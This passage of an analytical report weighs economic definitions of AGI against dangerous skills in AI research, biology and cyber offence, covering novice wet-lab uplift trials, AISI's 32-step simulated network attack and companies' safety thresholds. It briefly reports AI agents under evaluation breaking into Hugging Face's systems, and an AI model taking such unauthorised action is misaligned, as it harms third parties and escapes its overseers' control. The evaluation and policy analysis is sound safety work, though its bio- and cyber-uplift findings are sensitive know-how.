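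Anthropic's own figures so far fit what Erdil and Barnett would predict. AI writes most of the code, but as of August 2026 it did none of the company's AI research without people. The estimated strength of the feedback loop, 0.56, is also too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

Their critics can point to signs that AI research is speeding up. METR found that Anthropic's pace of development had doubled in a year, though outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase AI caused. Redwood Research's 2026 post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports much faster progress on large software engineering (SWE) tasks whose results are easy to check. Its author raised their estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15 to just under 30 per cent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further in *Automating AI Research*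 (2026), writing reluctantly that he now expects AI to automate the whole process of AI research.

Erdil and Besiroglu were much more doubtful in 2025. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, whose host is an investor in their company, Mechanize, they gave timelines of 2045 or later and rejected an intelligence explosion, though they expected explosive economic growth. Yet Mechanize began with software engineering, the occupation closest to AI research, because it saw the best business opportunity there. AI laboratories have the same reason to start with software.

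The prediction that AI will automate ordinary work first assumes that employers outside AI laboratories adopt AI soon after it can do their work. If the share of American firms using AI kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would take nearly five years to reach 50%. But a laboratory can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends. So even if AI became capable of office work and AI research at the same time, the public might see AI progress speed up before many jobs disappeared.

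## Biology and cyber offence: harm that wages do not record

Biology and cyber offence, unlike AI research, matter mainly because a few people could use either skill to do enormous damage, nearly all of it to strangers. Wages don't reflect this damage because it is an externality. American microbiologists would still earn about $1.8 billion a year if the chance of a deliberate pandemic doubled. We therefore have to estimate the harm directly to weigh these skills.

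### Expected harm in a year

Expected harm is the average damage per year over a very long run, including all the years in which nothing happens. In its simplest form it is

H = N × p × D

Here N is the number of people able to carry out an attack, p is the chance that any one of them tries and succeeds in a given year, and D is the damage from a successful attack.

The following figures are invented. Suppose 1,000 people could start a pandemic, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying and succeeding in a given year, and a pandemic does $10 trillion of damage. An attack would then happen about once a century, and expected harm would be $100 billion a year. If AI raised the number of people who could start one to 10,000 and nothing else changed, attacks would come about once a decade, and expected harm would be $1 trillion a year. That is more than 30 times the combined earnings of everyone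 in the wide count of biology.

If the chance per person were 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 100,000, and nothing else changed, expected harm would start at $100 million a year and rise to $1 billion, which is less than the microbiologists' payroll. An economic definition that gives biology almost no weight would then be about right.

AI adds 9,000 able people in both versions. The expected harm they add equals the microbiologists' payroll if each has a 1 in 50 million chance of carrying out an attack in a given year, and the wide count's entire $31 billion payroll if the chance is about 1 in 3 million. We can't tell from history whether the true chance is above or below these thresholds. If 1,000 able people each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year, fifty years would still pass without an attack 61 per cent of the time, so fifty years without an attack is compatible with a chance that high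 as well as with lower ones.

The formula also assumes that newly able people behave like those who already had the skill. People who have the skill today are mostly scientists, with careers to lose and colleagues who would notice misuse. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, fear that one motivated person with AI could do what used to take a team of experts. Someone who learns the skill in order to attack is much more likely to attack than a university microbiologist, so p could rise along with N. But if most of the new people are only curious, the average p would fall.

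AI might also raise D by helping someone design a worse pathogen. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report in their review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, that no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. The closest result they describe is 16 working viruses with AI-generated genomes. These viruses infect bacteria, not people.

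### Published estimates of the risk and the losses

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about future events, has collected probabilities that fit the formula. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people how likely it was that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Laboratory accidents counted as human-caused. The 77 were 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

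The median answer was 0.3 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold difference. The uncertainty about wages is small by comparison, since the outer limit for all three domains together was about 28 times the narrow count.

COVID-19 is the obvious yardstick for the damage. In *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (2020), the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that the pandemic would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion if it ended by autumn 2021. About half was lost output, and the rest was the value they put on early deaths, at $7 million each, and on lasting ill health. At that rate, an outbreak that killed 100,000 people would cost $700 billion before any lost output, so $1 trillion is a fair figure for the smallest outbreak in the survey.

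| Yearly chance of a large human-caused outbreak | Expected harm if it costs $1 trillion | Expected harm if it costs $16 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (lowest quarter of forecasters) | $0.05bn | $0.8bn |
| 0.3% (median) | $3bn | $48bn |
| 0.7% (median if AI helped novices a great deal) | $7bn | $112bn |
| 1% (highest quarter) | $10bn | $160bn |

American microbiologists and biochemists together earn $6 billion a year, and everyone in the wide count of biology earns $31 billion. The median forecast therefore puts expected harm between half of the smaller payroll and one and a half times the larger one. The $16 trillion column is also conservative for a pandemic of that severity, because it leaves out every other country. A worse pandemic is possible, since the 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people, according to Grey and Segerie.

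The harm that AI adds is only part of the expected harm from all causes. Parry and colleagues asked their respondents to imagine a trial in which 25 per cent of novices with AI succeeded at key laboratory tasks, against 5 per cent of those without. The median risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, which adds between $4 billion and $64 billion a year to the expected harm. If 50 per cent of participants succeeded, the median was 1.3 per cent.

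These answers imply a weaker link than the formula does. A tenfold rise in ability, from 5 to 50 per cent, raised the forecast risk only a little over fourfold. Part of the reason is probably that the survey counted accidents and that some attackers are already skilled. Neither of these risks depends much on how many novices AI has taught.

### The trial with 153 novices

Researchers can partly test how much AI raises N. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models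 ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI achieved (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a gap this size in either direction.

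The people with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at one of the core tasks about six days sooner. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the success rate per task was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without. The 95 per cent range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have lowered novices' success rate somewhat or more than doubled it.

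A 1.4-fold gain on one task is modest, but an attacker has to complete every task in a chain. If the tasks were independent, a 1.4-fold gain on each of three would multiply to about 2.7-fold. That is still far below the tenfold increase in the invented example, and the completion rates in the trial show no gain.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

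The result surprised most respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The median prediction was 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. The virologists' predictions were furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent. When 65 of the forecasters saw the results and answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

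Participants in the trial worked under conditions that were easier than a real attacker's in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which a novice would otherwise have to find, and they simplified some of the work. But participants could study only during the sessions, and they had four hours of training in using AI and eight weeks in total. Four in ten of those with AI never uploaded a picture to it. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

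### Hands-on skill and wrong advice

The most popular explanation for the trial's result is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by doing and find hard to put into words. A novice may follow a written procedure exactly and still fail without it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI grew less convinced that it was helping, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

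AI appears much stronger on tests that involve no hands-on work. Chan and colleagues report that the best model scored 43.8 per cent on a set of specialised questions about laboratory problems, while virologists answering in their own areas scored 22.1 per cent. They also describe a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. If hands-on skill explains the gap between these scores and the laboratory result, AI that only gives advice will raise N slowly, however capable it becomes.

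A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), casts doubt on that explanation. The three worked with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND to re-examine the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. They concentrated on one task that began with choosing the right materials, a decision anyone could make at a computer.

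Wrong plans, and not only poor lab skills, explain why so few people in the AI group finished the task. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of them, or 21 per cent, finished. But the notebooks show that 27 people in the group had used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and four more had used the wrong method. Only 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of those, or 41 per cent, finished. Many of the others had followed wrong advice from AI. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions.

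This matters because better models can correct wrong advice but not poor bench skills. The 41 per cent success rate probably overstates what everyone would achieve with good advice, since people who arrived at a workable plan may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. Both wrong advice and poor bench skills seem to have limited people in 2025, and only a new trial can show how much of the barrier remains.

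Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they and their SecureBio colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, and that relying on attackers' inexperience is a poor security strategy. This is a judgement they have not tested, but some of the trial's results support it. More than half of the novices without AI managed the cell-growing task, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, and five people completed the whole core sequence using only the internet.

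Biological technicians, who do much of this hands-on work, receive only 0.04 per cent of American wages. If the need for their kind of skill stops would-be attackers, a wage-weighted score puts almost no weight on one of the things that limit the risk.

### Trials since 2025

Nobody appears to have published a completed laboratory trial with models from 2026. METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run the 2025 trial, proposes repeating such trials about every six months. AI companies released four new frontier models while participants in the 2025 trial were still in the laboratory. That trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of building a leading set of biology test questions, and METR thinks the shortage of people who can organise such work is a bigger obstacle than money.

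Most other studies are small or done on paper. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) compares those published between 2023 and 2026. Two earlier laboratory trials had eight and ten participants. Another controlled trial reported an uplift of 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, without a statistical test.

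The newest example is a small trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Novices wrote a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with help from either an early version of Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that, given the small sample and one extreme result, neither model gives novices material help. That conclusion is too strong, because a trial too small to detect an effect can't show that there isn't one. The company says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

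Forecasters who saw the 2025 results don't expect much change. They predicted that 7 per cent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in 2030. These predictions may be too low, since AI has often improved faster on tests than forecasters predicted. The forecasters also made them before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the failure came from bad advice.

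The greater risk may come from people with more skill than beginners. Chan and colleagues think people with some university biology could gain more from AI than beginners, because they ask better questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment. Specialists in government programmes need less help, but a small improvement in their work could matter more than a large improvement in a beginner's. METR says trials with teams of experts are much harder to design, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

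AI still falls short on some expert decisions. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had chosen their next experiment, then compared the agents' choices with the scientists'. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the five tested, met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints were often enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge. Reilly and colleagues work for Gamow Labs, which built the test, and they ran each agent only once per task. Matching one laboratory's decision is also a strict standard, since another choice might have worked.

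### Cyber offence: attackers who can be copied

Wage surveys leave out criminal hackers, but the damage from an attack is sometimes known. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused more than $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate. That is about 40 per cent of what all information security analysts in the United States earn in a year.

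In cyber offence, researchers can test whether AI does the whole job, whereas in biology they mostly test how much it helps a person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, built a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, from first exploring it to gaining full control. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), by AISI researchers and co-authors, compared models released over 18 months. With the same computing budget for each attempt, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8.

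Giving the models ten times as much computing also raised the number of steps they completed by up to 59 per cent, and the operator needed no extra skill to get the improvement. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that Mythos Preview could take over a well-defended company's network.

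A 32-step attack works only if every step works. If each step had the same, independent chance of success, a system that was 90 per cent reliable at each step would complete the whole attack about 3 per cent of the time. At 96.3 per cent it would succeed 30 per cent of the time, as Mythos Preview did, and at 99 per cent it would succeed 72 per cent of the time. The steps in a real attack differ in difficulty, but small gains in reliability can still turn a system that almost never succeeds into one that usually does.

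AI systems have also carried out attacks outside tests. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, AI agents it was evaluating for cyber skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Copying is the main difference between an AI attacker and a human one. A criminal group that wants to double its staff has to find, pay and trust twice as many skilled people. Someone with an AI system that can attack networks only needs more computing power. The formula for expected harm then needs one more term, because each person can make many attempts:

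H = N × m × q × D

Here N is the number of active attackers, m is the number of attempts each makes in a year, q is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is again the damage from a success. As another invented example, suppose 1,000 criminals each make ten attempts a year, one attempt in 100 succeeds, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI agents let each criminal make 1,000 attempts a year, the expected harm rises to $10 billion a year, even though the number of criminals and the chance of success stay the same.

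Ordinary cyber crime is also common enough to count, so its m, q and D are much less of a guess than the chance of a deliberate pandemic. But a rare attack that disables a power grid or a payment system is as hard to estimate as a pandemic.

### Defenders gain too

People who defend computer systems use the same skills as attackers, and AI helps both. A model that finds a flaw for a criminal can also find it for the company that wrote the software. Defenders have the advantage that they can read their own code and test their own systems openly, and one fix can protect everyone who uses the program. An AI company can also give its newest model to defenders first.

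Good defence lowers q, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If defenders in the invented example used AI to cut that chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the hundredfold rise in attempts would do no extra harm. Whether AI makes networks safer or more dangerous therefore depends on whether attack or defence improves faster, and testing only attacking skill can't show which.

The main argument that attackers have the advantage is that patches protect only the machines they are installed on, and hospitals, small firms and factories with old equipment are often slow to install them. Suppose a program runs on a million machines and half of the unpatched ones receive the patch each week. After four weeks, 62,500 are still unpatched. Human criminals could attack only some of them, but many copies of an AI agent could try them all. Attackers can also learn from a published patch where the flaw was.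 AI has already helped people find more flaws in some widely used software, but this improves security only if maintainers can keep up with the repairs.

Defenders' early access to new models doesn't last long. Models that anyone can download usually catch up with the best closed ones within about a year, and people who download them can remove the safeguards. A large bank can probably use a head start of a few months to search its own systems for vulnerabilities, but a small hospital has nobody to do this.

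A wage-weighted score would rise by the same amount whether defenders used a new AI skill to fix security flaws or criminals used it to find them.

Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes an effort that is also defensive, Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab has £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. It aims to speed up research on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. AI may design a vaccine in days, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of patients.

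The best time to stop a biological attack may be before the attacker obtains physical DNA. A design on a computer is harmless until someone turns it into DNA, usually by ordering it from a company, which can check the order and the customer. Chan and colleagues call this step a critical control point, but add that AI-assisted design is putting the screening under strain, so the checks have to improve along with the models. Cyber attackers don't have to go through an equivalent supplier, except perhaps the company that runs the AI model.

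### Physical work as the dividing line

| | Biology | Cyber offence |
|---|---|---|
| What limits the number of attempts | laboratory, materials and weeks of hands-on work | computing power and exposed targets |
| Main test | 5.2% of novices with AI succeeded, 6.6% without (2025) | AI completed the whole simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts (2026) |
| Who did the work in the test | people with advice from AI | AI alone |
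| Damage from one success | up to trillions of dollars | usually far smaller, over $10 billion for NotPetya |
| How well people know the chance of success | hardly at all | fairly well for common attacks |
| Slow step in defence | testing, making and distributing vaccines | installing corrections |

A biological attack requires physical work that a cyber attack doesn't. AI can therefore increase the number of cyber attacks as soon as it is good enough, while in biology it mostly increases the number of people who know what to do. Cyber offence is the more immediate problem in 2026, but biology probably still contributes more to the chance of a catastrophe, because a pathogen that spreads between people keeps doing damage without further effort from the attacker.

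AI's skills in biology and cyber offence have improved well ahead of its use in ordinary jobs. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94 per cent of virology experts on questions in their own specialities, according to METR. Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack in the spring of 2026, when only about a fifth of American firms used AI. A system that can break into networks can probably also write a good deal of ordinary software, but all software developers together earn only 2.3 per cent of wages.

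The need for manual laboratory skill may not limit biological attacks for long. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems that wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly, and others that ran robots to grow cells about as well as people do. These systems worked in well-equipped laboratories on routine procedures. If such laboratories become common and accept outside work, the number of attempted attacks would depend on money and access, as it does in cyber offence, and checks on who may use the laboratories would matter more than a novice's manual skill.

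## Whether safety thresholds rest on economic definitions

AI companies and lawmakers have to decide when a system is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. If they waited until it could do most paid work, they would probably act too late, as AI's early progress in cyber offence suggests.

Few AI rules have rested on economic definitions. The clearest examples are a promise in OpenAI's charter and a clause in its contract with Microsoft. By November 2026 the clause was gone and the promise was in doubt. The safety rules that companies and governments now apply name dangerous skills directly.

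### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it, typically once the rival is more likely than not to reach AGI within two years.

A rival might have a system that could break into well-defended networks and teach novices to grow pathogens, but could do only a tenth of paid work. OpenAI's promise to stop competing would depend on a forecast of whether the rival would reach AGI within two years, not on what its system could already do. If the chance were 30 per cent, OpenAI could go on competing.

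Skill in AI research could trigger the promise earlier. If a rival's system did most of the rival's AI research, the rival might soon have a system that could do most other work too. Its chance of reaching AGI could then pass 50 per cent while its current system still did little other work. Skill in biology or cyber offence would not change that chance in this way.

The charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", and the rival would also have to be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", so outsiders would have found it hard to show that OpenAI had broken its promise.

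Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project, after Altman left that promise out of his April 2026 principles. He did not withdraw the charter, and he wrote that OpenAI might at times have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This statement could lead to a pause for any kind of danger, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing or to help anyone. Altman also promised to be open about when and why the company's principles change, but he did not explain what had happened to the old promise.

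### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received a licence to some of OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technology. Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Willison (2026) followed the clause's wording through seven years of announcements and press reports.

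| Date | Test for AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | the charter's definition was the only public one | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| 2023, as reported in 2024 | systems able to generate about $100 billion in total profits | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and independent experts verify it | revenue sharing, exclusive rights, access to research methods |
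| April 2026 | none | nothing |

The $100 billion in the reported profit test was the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive over the life of their investment. A system that could shut down a power grid would not obviously have met the test if OpenAI never sold it, while a popular chatbot with no dangerous skills could have met it with enough paying users. Because the reported wording referred to the ability to generate the profits, the companies could have argued about a forecast before the money came in.

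Microsoft (2025) announced the panel of experts in October 2025. If the panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. That access would end in 2030 in any case. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to dispute the declaration. Under the published terms, the panel would act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so a dangerous model would not by itself have led to a review.

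None of the published terms required either company to test models for dangerous skills. The contract could still have affected safety, because it determined which company could use the most capable systems. The October 2025 version extended Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", but the announcement did not describe the guardrails. The new terms also limited the size, measured by computing power, of any model Microsoft might build with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI.

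In April, OpenAI (2026) announced the terms that replaced the earlier ones. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but other companies can now have one too. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same.

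### Rules that name dangerous skills

A frontier safety framework is a company's policy for catastrophic risks. It sets capability thresholds and lists the safeguards the company will add when a model reaches them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last published in full in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI that improves AI. These are almost exactly the fields that an economic definition of AGI gives very little weight. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* cover similar areas.

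According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy research centre GovAI, companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Companies can show they comply with the EU act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give European regulators their framework. SB 53 requires large developers to publish one.

The table gives the thresholds in shortened form, with the year of the wording. Anthropic and Google DeepMind may have changed some details since.

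| Rule | AI research | Biology | Cyber offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2025) | as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
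| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | fully automates AI research, or keeps up five times the 2024 pace of progress for several months | helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human help | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help |
| Anthropic, lower level (2025) | does all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic | significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons | no formal threshold |
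| Anthropic, higher level (2025) | dramatically speeds up AI progress | substantially helps state weapons programmes | no formal threshold |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | substantially speeds up AI progress, or replaces any Google AI research team at similar cost | helps people with few or moderate resources enough to add severe harm | helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm |
| EU code of practice (2025) | a possible source of systemic risk; companies set the level | a named risk; companies set the level | a named risk; companies set the level |
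| California's SB 53 (2025) | not named | expert-level help with a weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage | an attack without meaningful human oversight that could do the same harm |

None of these thresholds depends on how much of the economy a model could automate. Several compare a model's work with human work, but only in the field concerned. For its High level in AI research, OpenAI compares a model with an engineer who helps AI researchers, so a model could reach that level without being able to keep a company's accounts.

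AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's thresholds, which compare a novice who has AI with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. In the 2025 laboratory trial, the control group used the internet as it was in 2025. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and still give novices no measurable advantage in a similar trial, if websites and videos had improved since 2021 and helped both groups equally.

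When a model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry, OpenAI has to protect it from theft and, before releasing it, make it harder to misuse. At the High level in cyber offence, OpenAI probably also has to guard against the model acting on its own inside the company. At the High level in AI research, it only has to secure the model against theft. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also reports that in April 2025 the company had not yet specified its safeguards for Critical models.

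Anthropic has moved further from fixed levels. In its first policy, from 2023, it promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, centres on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and the old levels appear in an appendix. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

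### How well the thresholds work

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The scoring involved judgement, covered what companies wrote rather than what they did, and was done before the 2026 revisions.

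The main faults in companies' safety policies are unrelated to economic definitions. Companies use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and often write only that they "may consider" a pause. Some compare their risks with those of competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet.

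Vague wording also weakens the law. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but violations are hard to establish when the company has promised very little. The maximum fine is also small, equal to about twelve minutes of Anthropic's sales at the revenue it reported for the first nine months of 2026.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on a general measure instead of a list of skills. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that he wants developers to agree on levels of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and not to go below a set level until they can better understand and monitor their models. Lower perplexity means better prediction. On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about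 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, the average probability given to the correct next piece of text rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the model at 0.76.

Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7. A general limit like this could cover dangerous skills that nobody thought to list. But developers test on different data, and as Pachocki acknowledges, perplexity doesn't correspond to particular tasks. Letting a model reason for longer also makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still release a model that is very good at breaking into networks. No other company had agreed to the proposal when he made it in November 2026.

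### The decisions of 2026

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber skills in its then-unreleased model Astra, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported eleven days later that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because models were reaching levels the company had only imagined when it wrote most of the document in 2023.

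On 1 September OpenAI placed the model, by then called GPT-6 Astra, at the Critical level for cyber offence, the first model it had put there. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The designation required stronger safeguards.

The company acted on Astra's skill in cyber offence without having to settle whether Astra was AGI, which people still dispute. An economic definition would have missed this skill, because learning to do all the paid work in cyber offence would hardly have changed Astra's wage-weighted score. Critics of economic definitions recommend acting on such skills.

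Anthropic made a similar distinction in biology when it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower chemical and biological level but not the higher one, which concerns novel weapons. This difference would not show up in wage data, but it matters for safeguards, because filters that stop a novice from following a known recipe may not stop a skilled team from getting help with a new design.

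Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish article relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic activated part of its scaling policy in November, shortly before its planned share sale. It also mentions that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, criticised the company for racing to build AI that can build itself. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The dangers he described were cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control over models.

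These cases show that companies act on dangerous skills, but not that they act early enough. Each company tests its own models, decides whether they have reached a threshold, and can rewrite the threshold. OpenAI began revising its framework just as Astra approached the framework's highest level.

### Where money still enters

SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but they must publish a framework only if they and their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Developers with less revenue have lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents.

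The revenue floor spares young companies paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded laboratory could use a very capable model only for its own AI research and sell nothing, so its revenue would be zero however fast its models improved. Lawmakers could close this gap by also counting what a company spends on computing power.

SB 53 also defines catastrophe partly in money, but it counts the damage from a single incident, not anyone's pay.

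A model reaches one of Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research if it can replace a team of Google's AI researchers at about the same total cost. Cost is a reasonable guide to how much Google would use such a model. But a government in a race with a rival might pay ten times what human researchers cost, so a model could be dangerous before it was cheap enough to reach the threshold.

Sarma and colleagues apply a share-of-work measure to AI research alone. They recommend that governments reconsider their plans if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research or can complete software projects of several weeks by themselves. Passing the 50 per cent mark would mean that plans based on slow progress needed revision, but it would not oblige anyone to stop.

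An AI that did half of AI research would add less than 0.2 percentage points to a wage-weighted score for the whole economy, so a safety threshold set at half of AI research is far more sensitive than an economic definition of AGI. But that threshold also depends on how the work is weighted, because "half" could refer to tasks, hours or lines of code.

Measured by lines of code, Anthropic has already passed RAND's threshold. The share of its research that AI leads is a closer match to "substantially automated". That share was 26 per cent in August and would pass 50 per cent around February 2027 if it kept rising by about four percentage points a month. Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to agree on a standard way to track this, but warn that a company may not want to publish such figures unless its rivals do too.

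### Harms that lists of dangerous skills miss

Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The last condition rules out most harms that build up slowly and can be repaired by governments. Mass unemployment could be plausible, severe and easy to measure, but it would probably spread over years, and governments could respond with benefits, retraining or new taxes.

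Suppose AI could do half of all paid work in the United States, for which workers earn $5.4 trillion a year, at a fifth of what people cost. If employers switched entirely, workers would lose $5.4 trillion a year in pay unless they found other jobs, and AI companies and their suppliers would receive about $1.1 trillion a year. If the AI had no special skill in biology, cyber offence or AI research, it might cross none of the thresholds in OpenAI's framework. A wage-weighted score would rise to 0.5, giving anyone who watched it some warning.

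Concentrated power is harder to leave out under OpenAI's own criteria, because it could be irremediable. A government or company that used AI in place of soldiers, officials and engineers would need far less cooperation from the public and might be very hard to remove. Altman's April 2026 principles begin with a promise to resist the use of AI to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". Yet OpenAI's framework has no threshold for concentrated power, perhaps because there is no agreed way to measure it.

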